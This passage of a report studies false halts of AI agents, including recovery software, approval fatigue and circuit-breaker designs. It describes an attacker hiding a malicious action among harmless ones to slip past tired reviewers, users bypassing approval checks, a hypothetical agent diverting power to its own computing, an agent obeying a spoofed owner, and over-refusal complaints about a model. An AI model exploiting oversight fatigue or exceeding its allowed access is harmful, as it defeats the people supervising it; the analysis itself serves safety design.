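After a false halt, though, compensation may be the wrong response. The flight was a good purchase, and cancelling it straight away would turn a short delay into a lost booking. There is little reason to cancel while almost 24 hours of the refund period remain. Near the end of that period, the choice depends on whether the trip is still likely to go ahead. If buying the ticket again later would cost $60 more, cancelling is worthwhile when:

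(chance the trip falls through) × $600 > (chance it goes ahead) × $60

That is true once the chance of the trip falling through exceeds about 9%. A system that compensates automatically as soon as an agent stops does not make this comparison.

### What tests of recovery software have found

Perera and colleagues built a recovery manager called RAC that runs outside the language model and logs every tool call. When a step fails, RAC retries it if the fault seems temporary, pausing between attempts, and then looks for another way to do the step. If that fails too, it works backwards through the log and carries out the compensating actions. Developers can specify which action compensates for which, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", or leave the language model to work this out.

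RAC was compared with SagaLLM and ordinary agents on simulated customer-service tasks. In the telecom tasks, an ordinary agent succeeded 45% of the time, SagaLLM 100% and RAC 99%. However, declining a task and leaving nothing behind also counted as success. RAC completed 99% of the telecom tasks and SagaLLM only 2%, so a system can have a high success rate and still leave most tasks unfinished.

Perera and colleagues also wrote three problems with failures that the instructions did not mention. In the hardest, the agent books flights for three people, the third booking always fails, and the agent has to cancel the first two. They ran each problem three times with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash:

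| Problem | Ordinary agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scheduling jobs on machines that break down briefly | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Scheduling jobs on machines that break down for good | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Group booking with a failed third flight | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Small differences mean little with three runs each. The researchers also had to repair SagaLLM's published code before testing it, so its scores may understate the original. Still, the ordinary agent failed every time, and written instructions helped only when the fault was temporary.

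Attempts at recovery can also become excessive. When the researchers removed their limits on time and computing, SagaLLM kept replanning for machines that had permanently broken down, and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before it stopped. Even with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, all four systems failed the group booking in all three runs. Newer models may do better, but they would also need tools that make cancellation possible.

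If RAC can't find a compensating action for a step, it treats the step as having had no lasting effect. This is a weakness for the trip, because RAC could leave an email to the hosts uncorrected.

Atomix takes more care with steps that nobody can undo. In Mohammadi and colleagues' example of a holiday booking, the agent can reserve the flight, hotel and car immediately because the software can cancel them later, but the software holds back the confirmation email until the whole transaction is ready to become final. If the transaction fails, the software cancels the reservations and deletes the unsent email.

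They tested Atomix on 30 simulated retail tasks in which each tool call had a 30% chance of going wrong. That is far harsher than normal use, since a task with ten calls would avoid every fault only about 3% of the time. They also sent messages to a real mail and web receiver after transactions that should have failed, with 500 trials for each method. In a third test, four agents worked on the same two orders while faults occurred.

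| Method | Retail tasks finished cleanly | Messages wrongly sent, out of 500 | Clean results with shared orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomix | 57% | 0 | 65% |
| Restarting from checkpoints | 53% | 200 | 25% |
| Sagas | 0–7% | 400 | 24% |
| No protection | 0–7% | 500 | 17% |

Checkpoints did about as well as Atomix on the retail tasks, with a difference of one task in 30, but much worse when a repeated step could send a second message or when several agents shared an order. Sagas failed most of the message trials because no compensating action can unsend an email.

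Atomix works only if developers classify each step correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled the messages as reversible, 300 of the 500 went out. A transaction with two irreversible steps can also fail between them, and no software on the agent's side can prevent that. Because Atomix makes later transactions wait for earlier ones that use the same resource, an agent that stops responding can delay other agents until the system stops waiting for it.

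*Cordon* (2026) follows a similar approach, holding back irreversible effects until the system has checked the whole task. This works well for justified halts because it can stop a hijacked agent's messages and payments before they go out. It also keeps half-finished work from getting out after a false halt, but the delay can still cost the user money. If the system had held back the $600 payment until the agent had a visa appointment, a day-long halt would have made the traveller miss that morning's fare, but not lose the whole price of the ticket.

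Perera et al. and Mohammadi et al. made individual steps fail while the recovery software kept running. Neither group tested a platform that stops healthy agents by mistake and later restarts them. A platform-wide halt could stop the recovery software too, and it could leave thousands of agents to restart at the same time.

### Damage that stopping an agent does not repair

Recovery software can act only on what it controls. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of the legal power to halt AI systems, describes two scenarios in which a halt comes too late to help. In one, an agent sells a client's investments faster than the client can read the confirmations. Stopping the agent leaves the client in cash, and buying the investments back is slow and expensive. In the other, an agent that allocates electricity diverts power to its own computing and shuts down the desalination plants that supply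 most of a country's drinking water. The plants take days to recover after the agent stops.

The halt is justified in both scenarios because the agent does the damage. A false halt could cause similar damage by interrupting an agent that was doing the same job properly. Suppose an agent is moving $1 million from one fund to another and a false alarm stops it after the sale and before the purchase. If the second fund rises by 2% during the halt, the client needs another $20,000 to buy the same number of shares. The client would gain if the price fell, but had not chosen to take the risk of a price change.

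The desalination plants raise a different problem. If they depend on an agent to share out electricity, stopping the agent for five minutes might shut them down for days. Perez compares such systems to chemical plants, which operators must shut down in a set order because a sudden stop can cause an accident. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk AI systems "in a safe state", but doesn't define the term. For the interrupted trip, a safe state might mean a flight that the traveller can still cancel, or no bookings at all.

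A halt may also fail to stop the step already under way. Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt an agent, including the model, its connections to tools and the server that runs its program. Stopping the model prevents new instructions, but the program may still carry out those it has already received. If the platform stops the travel agent's model just after it has issued the payment instruction, the airline may still charge the traveller's card $600, even though the operator's log would show that the agent had been halted.

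Perez proposes delaying when certain actions become final, for example by holding a transfer before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable. If the airline's charge became final only after an hour, an operator could stop the agent, investigate, and then cancel the payment or let it through. But harmless payments would also take an hour longer, so Perez would limit such delays to actions whose possible harm justifies them.

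The law gives operators little guidance on restarting a halted agent. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found none that specifies who may authorise a return to service or what evidence they need.

### Mistaken suspensions and a platform-wide stop

There seems to be no published case of a platform halting AI agents by mistake and measuring the work they left unfinished. Perez's analysis of 1,213 incidents doesn't provide one, because it draws on reports of harm from AI systems, and in about 80% of the incidents nobody stopped the system. The nearest evidence comes from companies that suspended user accounts by mistake in 2026, including some accounts that gave people access to agents.

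| Mistake | Duration | Accounts affected | Published financial loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI suspends accounts, 5 June | 2 hours 42 minutes to the first fix | Not published | None |
| OpenAI cancels subscriptions, 25–26 June | About 10 hours | "A small number" | None |
| Discord bans users, from May | Up to about two months | About 8,200 | None |
| Meta suspends a protest group's Instagram account, 17 October | About 90 minutes, longer for its organisers | 1 | None |
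| Google disables a developer's account, 28 November | Less than a day | 1 | None |

The first case comes closest to a mistaken halt on an agent platform, because the suspensions also affected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) gives the time to the first fix, while IsDown's page of the same title (2026) lists the incident as lasting about 17 hours. Repair work may explain some of the difference, since OpenAI's status updates, as copied by Pingoru (2026), mention effects on subscriptions and credits that the company also had to correct. Nobody has reported how many coding tasks the suspensions interrupted.

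The mistaken cancellations later that month affected OpenAI's agent feature and its connections to other apps, according to OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026). Of these mistakes, the Discord bans affected the most accounts, but they involved ordinary users, not agents. Washenko (2026), in *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*, attributes the bans to faulty safety software.

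Meta's security system suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings Coalition on a day when the coalition was holding protests against President Trump across the United States. Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026) reports Meta's explanation that a tool from Anthropic's Claude had triggered the suspension by reading profiles, posts and hashtags in bursts, at about four times the normal rate. The system had correctly detected activity unlike a person browsing, but Meta said the suspension was an error. Meta did not say who was running the tool or why. The coalition lost an important way of reaching supporters during the protests, a loss that is hard to express in money.

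Google's automated checks for hijacked accounts led it to suspend a developer's account by mistake. The developer was trying to use Antigravity, the company's coding agent, but Google said the suspension had nothing to do with AI use, according to *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026). Sharma also describes a complaint from another developer, Ed Andersen, who said Google froze a payments account because of a purchase of fried chicken. He said the freeze stopped advertising income and then led to a YouTube channel's removal from the programme that pays its creators.

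The effects of a suspension can spread much further when the account belongs to a platform. Railway, which hosts other companies' software, said Google Cloud had caused a major outage by wrongly suspending its account, as Hale reported in *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* (2026). The outage interrupted the work of customers who had no dealings with Google Cloud.

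All the durations in the table are longer than the 30-minute hotel hold, and most are shorter than the 24-hour refund period. The five cases are not a fair sample, since they all became news or appeared on a status page, and companies may fix many shorter mistakes without announcing them. But they show that a suspended account may stay closed until someone finds the mistake, whereas an LULD pause in the stock market normally ends after five minutes.

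The longest platform-wide stop followed a government order. On 12 June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, according to Perez. The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards, which Anthropic called narrow and already known, so whether the danger justified the order is disputed. The halt was broader than the order because it also cut off Americans.

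Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July. Someone whose agent depended on it had to switch to another model or wait up to 19 days. In the travel example, the flight would have been two days away when access returned.

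## How repeated false halts wear away trust

A false halt can go on causing losses after the agent restarts. A traveller who misses a trip because of a day-long halt may book the next one by hand, and a hotel that keeps holding rooms for agents that never come back may stop holding them. Users who lose trust in agents this way give up useful work, and businesses give up sales. Platform staff can also lose trust in the alarm. After releasing a hundred healthy agents, they may release the next one without checking it, and so miss a real disturbance such as a hijacked agent.

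### Tornado warnings and the cry-wolf effect

Weather forecasters have long worried that false alarms teach people to ignore warnings, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tested whether these cost lives. They compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios:

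false-alarm ratio = warnings with no tornado ÷ all warnings

Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the false-alarm ratio was higher, even after accounting for the tornado's intensity and other influences. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio, which is a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%. The harm from false alarms was about as large as the benefit of longer advance warning. Simmons and Sutter concluded that forecasters could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes. A more sensitive safeguard for AI agents could likewise fail to reduce harm if people stop believing it.

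The study measured casualties, not how people responded to warnings. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) examined responses more directly, through interviews with people within a month of a tornado warning in their county. The county's actual false-alarm ratio helped predict whether people had taken protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. If people ignore warnings because they remember false ones, the ratio should affect both, so some other difference between the counties may explain part of the result.

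In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States in four surveys and found that neither the actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act, perhaps because people who follow warnings closely also notice the false ones. However, the average false-alarm ratio in respondents' counties was about 87%, and roughly 30% of respondents lived where every warning in five years had been false. The surveys are therefore weak evidence of how people would respond if most warnings were right.

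Experimental results also conflict. Lim and colleagues cite work by Bliss in which people responded to alarms in proportion to how likely they thought a real danger was. LeClerc and Joslyn, however, found that reducing false alarms did not significantly change compliance with winter weather warnings. Ripberger and colleagues found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service, so forecasters can't protect that trust simply by warning less often.

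### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

A household may hear a few tornado warnings a year, while the staff of an agent platform might review dozens of halts a day. Intensive care nurses are a closer comparison. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that they have to respond to an average of 150–400 alarms per patient per day, and cites research that found 86–99.5% of monitor alarms to be false. Nurses ignore some alarms and inappropriately switch others off. The US Food and Drug Administration and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, have attributed fatal incidents to this "alarm fatigue".

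Many hospital alarms are accurate but unnecessary. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* describes "nonactionable" alarms, where the monitor measures the patient correctly but nobody needs to respond, such as when oxygen dips briefly. They resemble LULD pauses triggered by very brief shortages of buyers. Fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms require action, according to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*.

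*AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* cites evidence that nurses' fatigue rises as the share of false alarms goes from 30% to 70%. But frequent alarms don't always make care unsafe. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* describes an earlier study of a newborn unit, where an alarm repeated if the problem lasted 45 seconds and no nurse had silenced or paused it. Repeated alarms for low oxygen or a slow heartbeat were infrequent, so the nurses seem to have coped, though some infants probably recovered before anyone responded.

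A monitor's alarm relies on a nurse to respond, whereas a halt stops the agent automatically. Fatigue can still make halts less effective by affecting how people choose the settings or decide whether to release the agent.

### How people answer agents' requests for approval

The best data on AI agents come from coding, where many agents stop to ask before they run a command or change a file. Each request is a small halt that ends when the user approves it. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, and a user who read each request carefully would approve those too, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

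An experiment commissioned by Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits growing fatigue. But about five in six testers approved the command even early on, so fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic was making the case for auto mode, its automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

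Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners directly. Their figures in this table come from the 107 people who answered questions about permissions, some of whom gave more than one answer:

| Response to approval requests | Share | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read them carefully | 47.7% of respondents | Salerno and colleagues |
| Skim them | 33.6% of respondents | Salerno and colleagues |
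| Approve by default | 20.6% of respondents | Salerno and colleagues |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% of respondents | Salerno and colleagues |
| Have bypassed checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of Claude Code users | Anthropic |
| Begin with checks bypassed | 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions | Anthropic |

The survey probably overstates how carefully people read, since few like to admit reading carelessly. One practitioner told the researchers that constant requests defeat "the point of being faster, because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

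People may also switch off approval requests because they have come to trust the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code users. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over the same range, the share of work steps that users interrupted rose from about 5% to 9%. Experienced users seem to approve less in advance and instead step in when something goes wrong. That works when a mistake can be undone, but not when a password has leaked.

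### Whether fewer requests make people more careful

If fatigue is the problem, people should catch more when an agent asks less often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by a coding agent. The imaginary reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of requests, and then becomes less reliable with each one:

reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (requests so far − capacity), but never below 0.2

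A reviewer with a capacity of 25 requests is down to 50% reliability after 50 requests. When the system asked about every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it asked about 64% of actions. An attacker can exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the system asked about 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it asked about 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

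Turan notes that these results follow from the assumption that reviewers tire. Anthropic's testers don't match the picture of reviewers who start out alert, because they caught only about a sixth of the dangerous commands early on.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people outside the software industry supervise a personal agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the agent's task, such as reading bank records to help with a trip budget. People who had to approve all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of those seven. When a model approved the eight safest actions and left ten to the user, people blocked 53.9%, so fewer requests didn't make them more vigilant. But the session lasted about 11 minutes, which is a poor test of fatigue that builds up over weeks. Some participants may also have welcomed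 the extra help.

### When users go elsewhere

Users who lose patience with false halts can also switch to another service. In 2026, users of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 made a surge of complaints that its safeguards blocked harmless requests, according to SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*. One developer posted *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy* on the forum of Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several companies. In its reply, Cursor agreed that there were many false positives and suggested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or Sonnet 4.6 instead.

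Anthropic would lose business if users followed the first two suggestions. Users who switched to Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's own model, would remain customers, but their requests would avoid the stricter filter. Either way, the new safeguard would no longer protect anyone from those users' requests. There seems to be no published figure for how many people switched.

Leaving can be a sensible response to false halts. Suppose an agent saves its user 20 minutes when it finishes a task and loses them an hour when a false halt interrupts it. The user gains on average as long as fewer than one task in four ends in a halt. Above that rate, the user is better off without the agent. A user who can't predict the halts may stop using it for urgent work much sooner, because a single interruption there matters more than the average.

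### When businesses stop holding rooms

Businesses that deal with agents have to judge whether an agent will finish what it starts. Market makers had to make a similar judgment on 24 August 2015, and they bid less because they couldn't tell whether an exchange would let their trades stand.

Suppose a hotel earns $4 more from an agent's booking than from the guest who would otherwise take the room. If the agent holds a room and never returns, the hotel loses $40 on average, because it sometimes fails to sell the room to anyone else. Offering free holds pays when:

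(chance the agent returns) × $4 > (chance it doesn't) × $40

The hotel gains from offering holds if fewer than about 9% of agents fail to return. At 5%, it gains an average of $1.80 per hold. If false halts raise the rate to 15%, it loses an average of $2.60. To break even at that rate, the hotel could ask for a deposit of about $17 and keep it if the agent fails to return. The traveller would then lose the deposit whenever a false halt outlasted the hold.

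The hotel could also cut its hold from 30 minutes to ten, which would reduce the cost of each abandoned hold but make agents' bookings more likely to fail. In the work-trip example, the room was still on hold after a five-minute halt. A ten-minute hold would have expired before the agent restarted. The hotel would see more failed bookings and have a reason to tighten its terms again.

If the hotel loses money even on these terms, it can refuse agents altogether. Unless it can tell one platform's agents from another's, it will refuse them all, and a reliable platform will lose business because of other platforms' false halts. No published study seems to have documented businesses responding to halts this way, but their incentives are close to those of the market makers in 2015.

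### How false halts lead to missed ones

Halts can lose their protective value if staff stop trusting them. The imaginary platform's 153 halts a day, nine of them justified, cost $1.53 million and saved $4.5 million. If staff release 60% of halted agents without checking them, and any hijacked agents among these go on to do their full damage, the saving falls to $1.8 million. Above about 66%, the halts cost more than they save.

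If staff behaved like the people in Bliss's experiments, they might check only about 6% of the halts, matching the share that are real. Every two days, they would then catch about one hijacked agent and release the other 17. This extrapolates from laboratory results, but it shows why a safeguard that is worth having in theory can still fail in practice.

People can also weaken a safeguard by making exceptions to it. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking for approval. Many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" options reduce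 fatigue but "silently widen the trusted surface", the range of actions that nobody checks.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that automatic approval, nicknamed "YOLO mode", contributed to the problems in 80 of them. The count doesn't show how risky automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many sessions used it without incident.

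Loosening a safeguard can look like an improvement because there are fewer halts, users complain less, and the log has no entry for a disturbance that the safeguard let through. An operator may learn of the missed halt only when the damage appears.

### Whether visible, well-explained halts keep trust

A halt need not reduce trust if people can see that it happened and understand why. Even a justified halt can look false to a user, who experiences the interruption but not the harm it prevented. Tornado warnings have the same problem. Trainor and colleagues point out that no official system tells the public when a warning was false or why, so people have to judge from what they see around them. Some count a warning as false if their own property was never at risk.

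Secrecy can damage trust even when a safeguard affects very few people. When Anthropic released Fable 5, one safeguard weakened the model's answers to requests about advanced AI development without telling the user. The company estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Within about a day, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible.

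In a statement reprinted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, while an invisible one can be narrower and produce fewer false positives. The company warned that after the change users might see more false positives while it refined the visible version. It accepted that risk, which suggests that it considered hidden interference worse for trust than an openly announced mistake.

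Flagged requests now produce a notice and go to a less capable model, and developers receive a reason for the refusal. Anthropic has used similar notices for later models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says users can also choose to have the conversation pause, then edit the message and try again. Nobody has published a measurement of whether these notices restored trust. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals, and explaining a halt will not satisfy someone who rejects its purpose.

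Explanations also don't guarantee good decisions. In Yan's experiment, every request described the agent's proposed action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. People who reviewed every action still approved about 40% of those that went beyond the task. They did better than the testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, but the tasks were too different to attribute this to the plain language.

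There is even less evidence on the effects of quick correction. Slow correction did harm in June 2024, when a false price for Berkshire Hathaway shares stayed on display and attracted buyers. For AI agents, no experiment seems to have compared users who receive a quick correction after a false halt with users who don't.

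## How agent platforms can make halts rarer and cheaper, and where the market comparison fails

Instead of halting an agent, a platform can slow it down, refuse a single action or hold a payment for a few minutes. These measures usually do less harm than a halt when the alarm is false. Researchers have proposed several such safeguards, some modelled on trading pauses, but have tested few of them.

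### Three proposals

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes circuit breakers for a market where AI agents buy and sell services from one another. Monitoring software would look for market-wide signs of trouble, such as a rapid rise in transactions or one group of agents taking an unusual share of the resources. The mildest response is to charge the fastest-moving agents more per transaction or limit how many requests they can send. The most severe is to pause all non-essential activity. Full operation resumes once someone has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

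This would give the platform the wider view that LULD lacked in 2015. But a milder measure such as a higher price slows an agent only if the agent takes cost into account, and one stuck in a loop may just spend more. The platform also has to decide in advance which activity is essential.

Reid and colleagues, in their report for the Australian government, propose limits at two levels. Each organisation would cap how fast its own agents act, how much they consume and how often they use a tool. The shared platform would monitor all the agents and slow or pause them when their combined use of a resource became too high. This second limit is needed because agents can exhaust a shared resource even when each uses a reasonable amount. For example, several agents sharing a daily allowance of requests to an outside service could use it up by noon, stalling all their tasks.

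They also propose that a person approve any irreversible or high-value transaction in advance, and that high-value commitments have a cancellation period. Both give people a chance to catch a mistake, but waiting for approval also delays harmless transactions.

Population-wide monitoring can also cause false halts. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, an online marketplace automatically suspends sales agents whose prices rise together, because they may be colluding. But honest sellers also raise prices together when a shared cost such as fuel goes up, so the marketplace could suspend all their agents at once.

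*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) gives the most detailed rules. Its system freezes an agent that makes more than 40 tool calls or sends more than 120 messages in one task. It also freezes an agent whose output differs in meaning from that of its last 20 tasks by more than two standard deviations. More than three freezes within 20 minutes trigger an "Emergency Stop", which halts the whole mission, the larger job the agents share.

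If the differences follow a bell curve, a limit of two standard deviations wrongly flags 2.28% of normal outputs. Suppose a mission's agents produce 150 outputs in 20 minutes. They would average 3.4 false freezes, with about a 45% chance of more than three, so the mission could easily stop with nothing wrong. AgentCity requires two separate scoring programs to agree before it freezes an agent. That would lower the rate, but perhaps not by much, since both programs score the same text.

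Ruan and Zhang's main remedy is to have people review the freezes. If a panel classifies a freeze as a false positive, it no longer counts towards an Emergency Stop, and the agent keeps its reputation score. This would prevent a chain of false alarms from stopping a mission, provided the panel decides before the next freeze. By default, the panel needs at least five members to decide, so its decision may often come too late. A cleared agent also restarts its task from the beginning, and could repeat a payment unless the recipient recognises the duplicate.

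An attacker could stop a mission by provoking a few harmless-looking anomalies. To make this harder, Ruan and Zhang raise the limit for agents with good reputations from three freezes to as many as six. They also double the counting period after each Emergency Stop, from 20 minutes to 40 and then 80. This seems to be a mistake, because a longer period makes the next stop easier to provoke. Four freezes spread evenly over 30 minutes would not trigger a stop under a 20-minute count, but they would under a 40-minute one.

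### What researchers have tested

None of the three proposals has measured results. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures still need to be developed in practice, and Reid and colleagues offer a framework for analysis, not a trial. Ruan and Zhang had run only small pilots with five agents when they published, and their main experiments were still in progress.

A milder measure is to refuse individual actions instead of stopping the agent. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a system in which everyone who deals with an agent checks each record it sends and rejects any that break the shared rules, whether or not the agent's owner cooperates. A guard that only the owner runs is weaker, because the owner can turn it off and it doesn't protect the other parties.

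A second check before blocking an action may reduce false alarms. In a test described in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), adding this check and exempting actions that only read data cut the share of harmless tasks blocked from 32.9% to 19.7%. The second check wrongly cleared one of 238 flagged malicious actions.

But adding a second check can make verdicts less accurate. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) reports a test in which an AI agent reviewed a classifier's verdicts on 60 possible frauds. The agent changed eight verdicts, six of them from right to wrong, which reduced the correct verdicts from 43 to 39. Its explanations were often coherent even when it was wrong, so a platform can't judge a reviewer by how convincing its explanations are.

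### A procedure for halting and restarting agents

The failures of August 2015 suggest eight steps for an agent platform. Nobody has tested them together.

| Step | Input | Rule | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Check the baseline | Current activity, the usual level and a second source | Continue normally if the second source fully explains the change | Both sources share a fault |
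| 2. Confirm briefly | A new measurement or a different test | Halt only if the problem is still there after a fixed time | The damage happens during the wait |
| 3. Slow before halting | The agent's rate of activity | Cap the rate during the check | A single action does the harm |
| 4. Stop at a safe point | A list of unfinished steps | Finish or cancel the current step and start no others | A hijacked agent finishes a harmful step |
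| 5. Keep status information flowing | The agent's state and its open commitments | Tell everyone affected what has stopped and when to expect news | The information is out of date, or helps an attacker |
| 6. Let recovery actions through | A list of permitted refunds, cancellations and corrections | Allow only actions that limit the damage | An attacker disguises a theft as a refund |
| 7. Resume in order | Saved records and a map of which tasks depend on which | Restart a few agents at a time, beginning with those that others need | The fault returns, or the backlog overloads a service |
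| 8. Review each halt | The log and what happened afterwards | Decide whether the halt was justified and correct the step that failed | Reviewers see the halts but not the disturbances the platform missed |

Steps 2 and 3 work best together. LULD's 15-second limit state combines them, since trading can continue at one price while buyers have a chance to return. For an agent, if p is the chance that the alarm is real, a wait is worthwhile when:

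p × (loss during the wait) < (1 − p) × (chance the check clears a false alarm) × (cost of a false halt)

Suppose one alarm in ten is real, the check clears 90% of false alarms, and a false halt costs $5,000. The right-hand side is then $4,050, so waiting makes sense if a real disturbance would do less than $40,500 of damage during the check. Slowing the agent reduces the damage per minute, which allows a longer check. The formula leaves out the risk that the check clears a real disturbance, so the true limit is somewhat lower.

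A platform has more time to confirm a problem when an agent goes wrong gradually. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened.

The platform should also check who ordered the halt before stopping an agent at step 4. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges on the instructions of a stranger, who had only changed a display name to match the owner's.

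Status information can keep one halt from causing others. If a waiting agent learns that its partner has paused, it can wait longer instead of treating the silence as a failure and triggering its own safeguard. *The CASE Framework* (2026) recommends limiting the average number of further failures each failure causes. It proposes placing circuit breakers where a map of the connections between agents shows that failures would spread.

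Step 6 is the hardest to make safe. *AESP* (2026), a design for payments by AI agents, takes the opposite approach. When an owner freezes an agent, the system rejects its pending requests and blocks every new action, even after a restart. This is sensible if the agent has been hijacked, but after a false alarm, a frozen travel-booking agent couldn't cancel a flight before the refund deadline. A safer compromise is to let a separate program cancel bookings and return money to the account it came from, but not send money anywhere else.

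Anthropic's restoration of its Claude models in June and July 2026 is a useful precedent for step 7. Perez recounts that Anthropic restored access in stages and released the models worldwide only after training a classifier to block the reported way around the safeguards. Similarly, the reopening reforms after 2015 required every exchange to wait for new price bands before resuming trading.

The last step should also cover a sample of agents the platform did not halt, so reviewers can estimate how many disturbances it missed.

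### A payment agent on the day of a holiday sale

Suppose an online shop has an agent that pays a supplier whenever a customer places an order. It usually makes 20 payments a minute, averaging $50 each. At 10:00 one morning the rate jumps to 200 a minute and sets off an alarm.

The platform first checks the baseline. The shop's calendar lists a holiday sale that day, and last year's sale reached 150 payments a minute. The sale could explain the rise, but an agent can also malfunction on the day of a sale.

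The platform therefore caps the agent at 40 payments a minute and spends one minute comparing payments with orders. It finds that the agent has requested 200 payments for 200 different orders, so nothing is wrong. At 10:01 the platform raises the cap to 400 payments a minute. The 160 waiting payments clear in 48 seconds, even as new ones arrive, and none is more than a minute late.

The platform never halts the agent, so it doesn't need steps 4 to 7. In its review, it records a false alarm and changes the baseline from payments per minute to payments per order, a ratio that should be one on both quiet and busy days. If it had halted the agent immediately and taken an hour to investigate, 12,000 payments would have been late.

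### The same agent in a runaway loop

Now suppose the sale starts slowly, with only 20 orders a minute, but the bank's confirmations have stopped reaching the agent. The agent assumes its payments have failed and keeps repeating them. The payment rate again jumps to 200 a minute, and the jump again looks innocent because the sale is on the calendar.

This time, the one-minute check shows 200 requested payments for only 20 orders. The cap has let 40 of them through. If nine in ten of those were repeats, the shop has overpaid by $1,800. Without a cap, it would have overpaid by $9,000 each minute.

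The platform now halts the agent and blocks new payments. Because the agent's records are wrong, the platform checks with the bank to see which payments have gone through. It tells the shop and its suppliers that payments are delayed but orders are still valid, and that it will send an update at 10:15. Without that message, a supplier's agent might treat a missing payment as a cancelled order. Meanwhile, a separate recovery program sends the bank a request to return the 36 duplicate payments.

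Engineers restore the confirmations at 10:31, when about 600 orders are waiting for payment. The platform uses the bank's list to remove any that the agent has already paid, then restarts the agent at 40 payments a minute, oldest orders first. New orders still arrive at 20 a minute, so the backlog takes about half an hour to clear. The platform then lifts the cap. In its review, the platform classifies the halt as justified and requires an identifier on each payment so that the bank can reject repeats.

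The check can tell the two cases apart only because orders and payments come from different systems. If a fault in the order system created 180 false orders a minute, every payment would match an order and the platform would lift the cap. Comparing payments with the money customers had paid, or with parcels leaving the warehouse, could reveal the fault, although the parcels might take hours to leave.

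### Where the market comparison fails

The payment agent is an easy case because the number of payments per order has an obvious correct value. LULD has a similar advantage because every security has a price, recent trades show roughly what that price should be, and a 5% move means much the same for one large company as for another.

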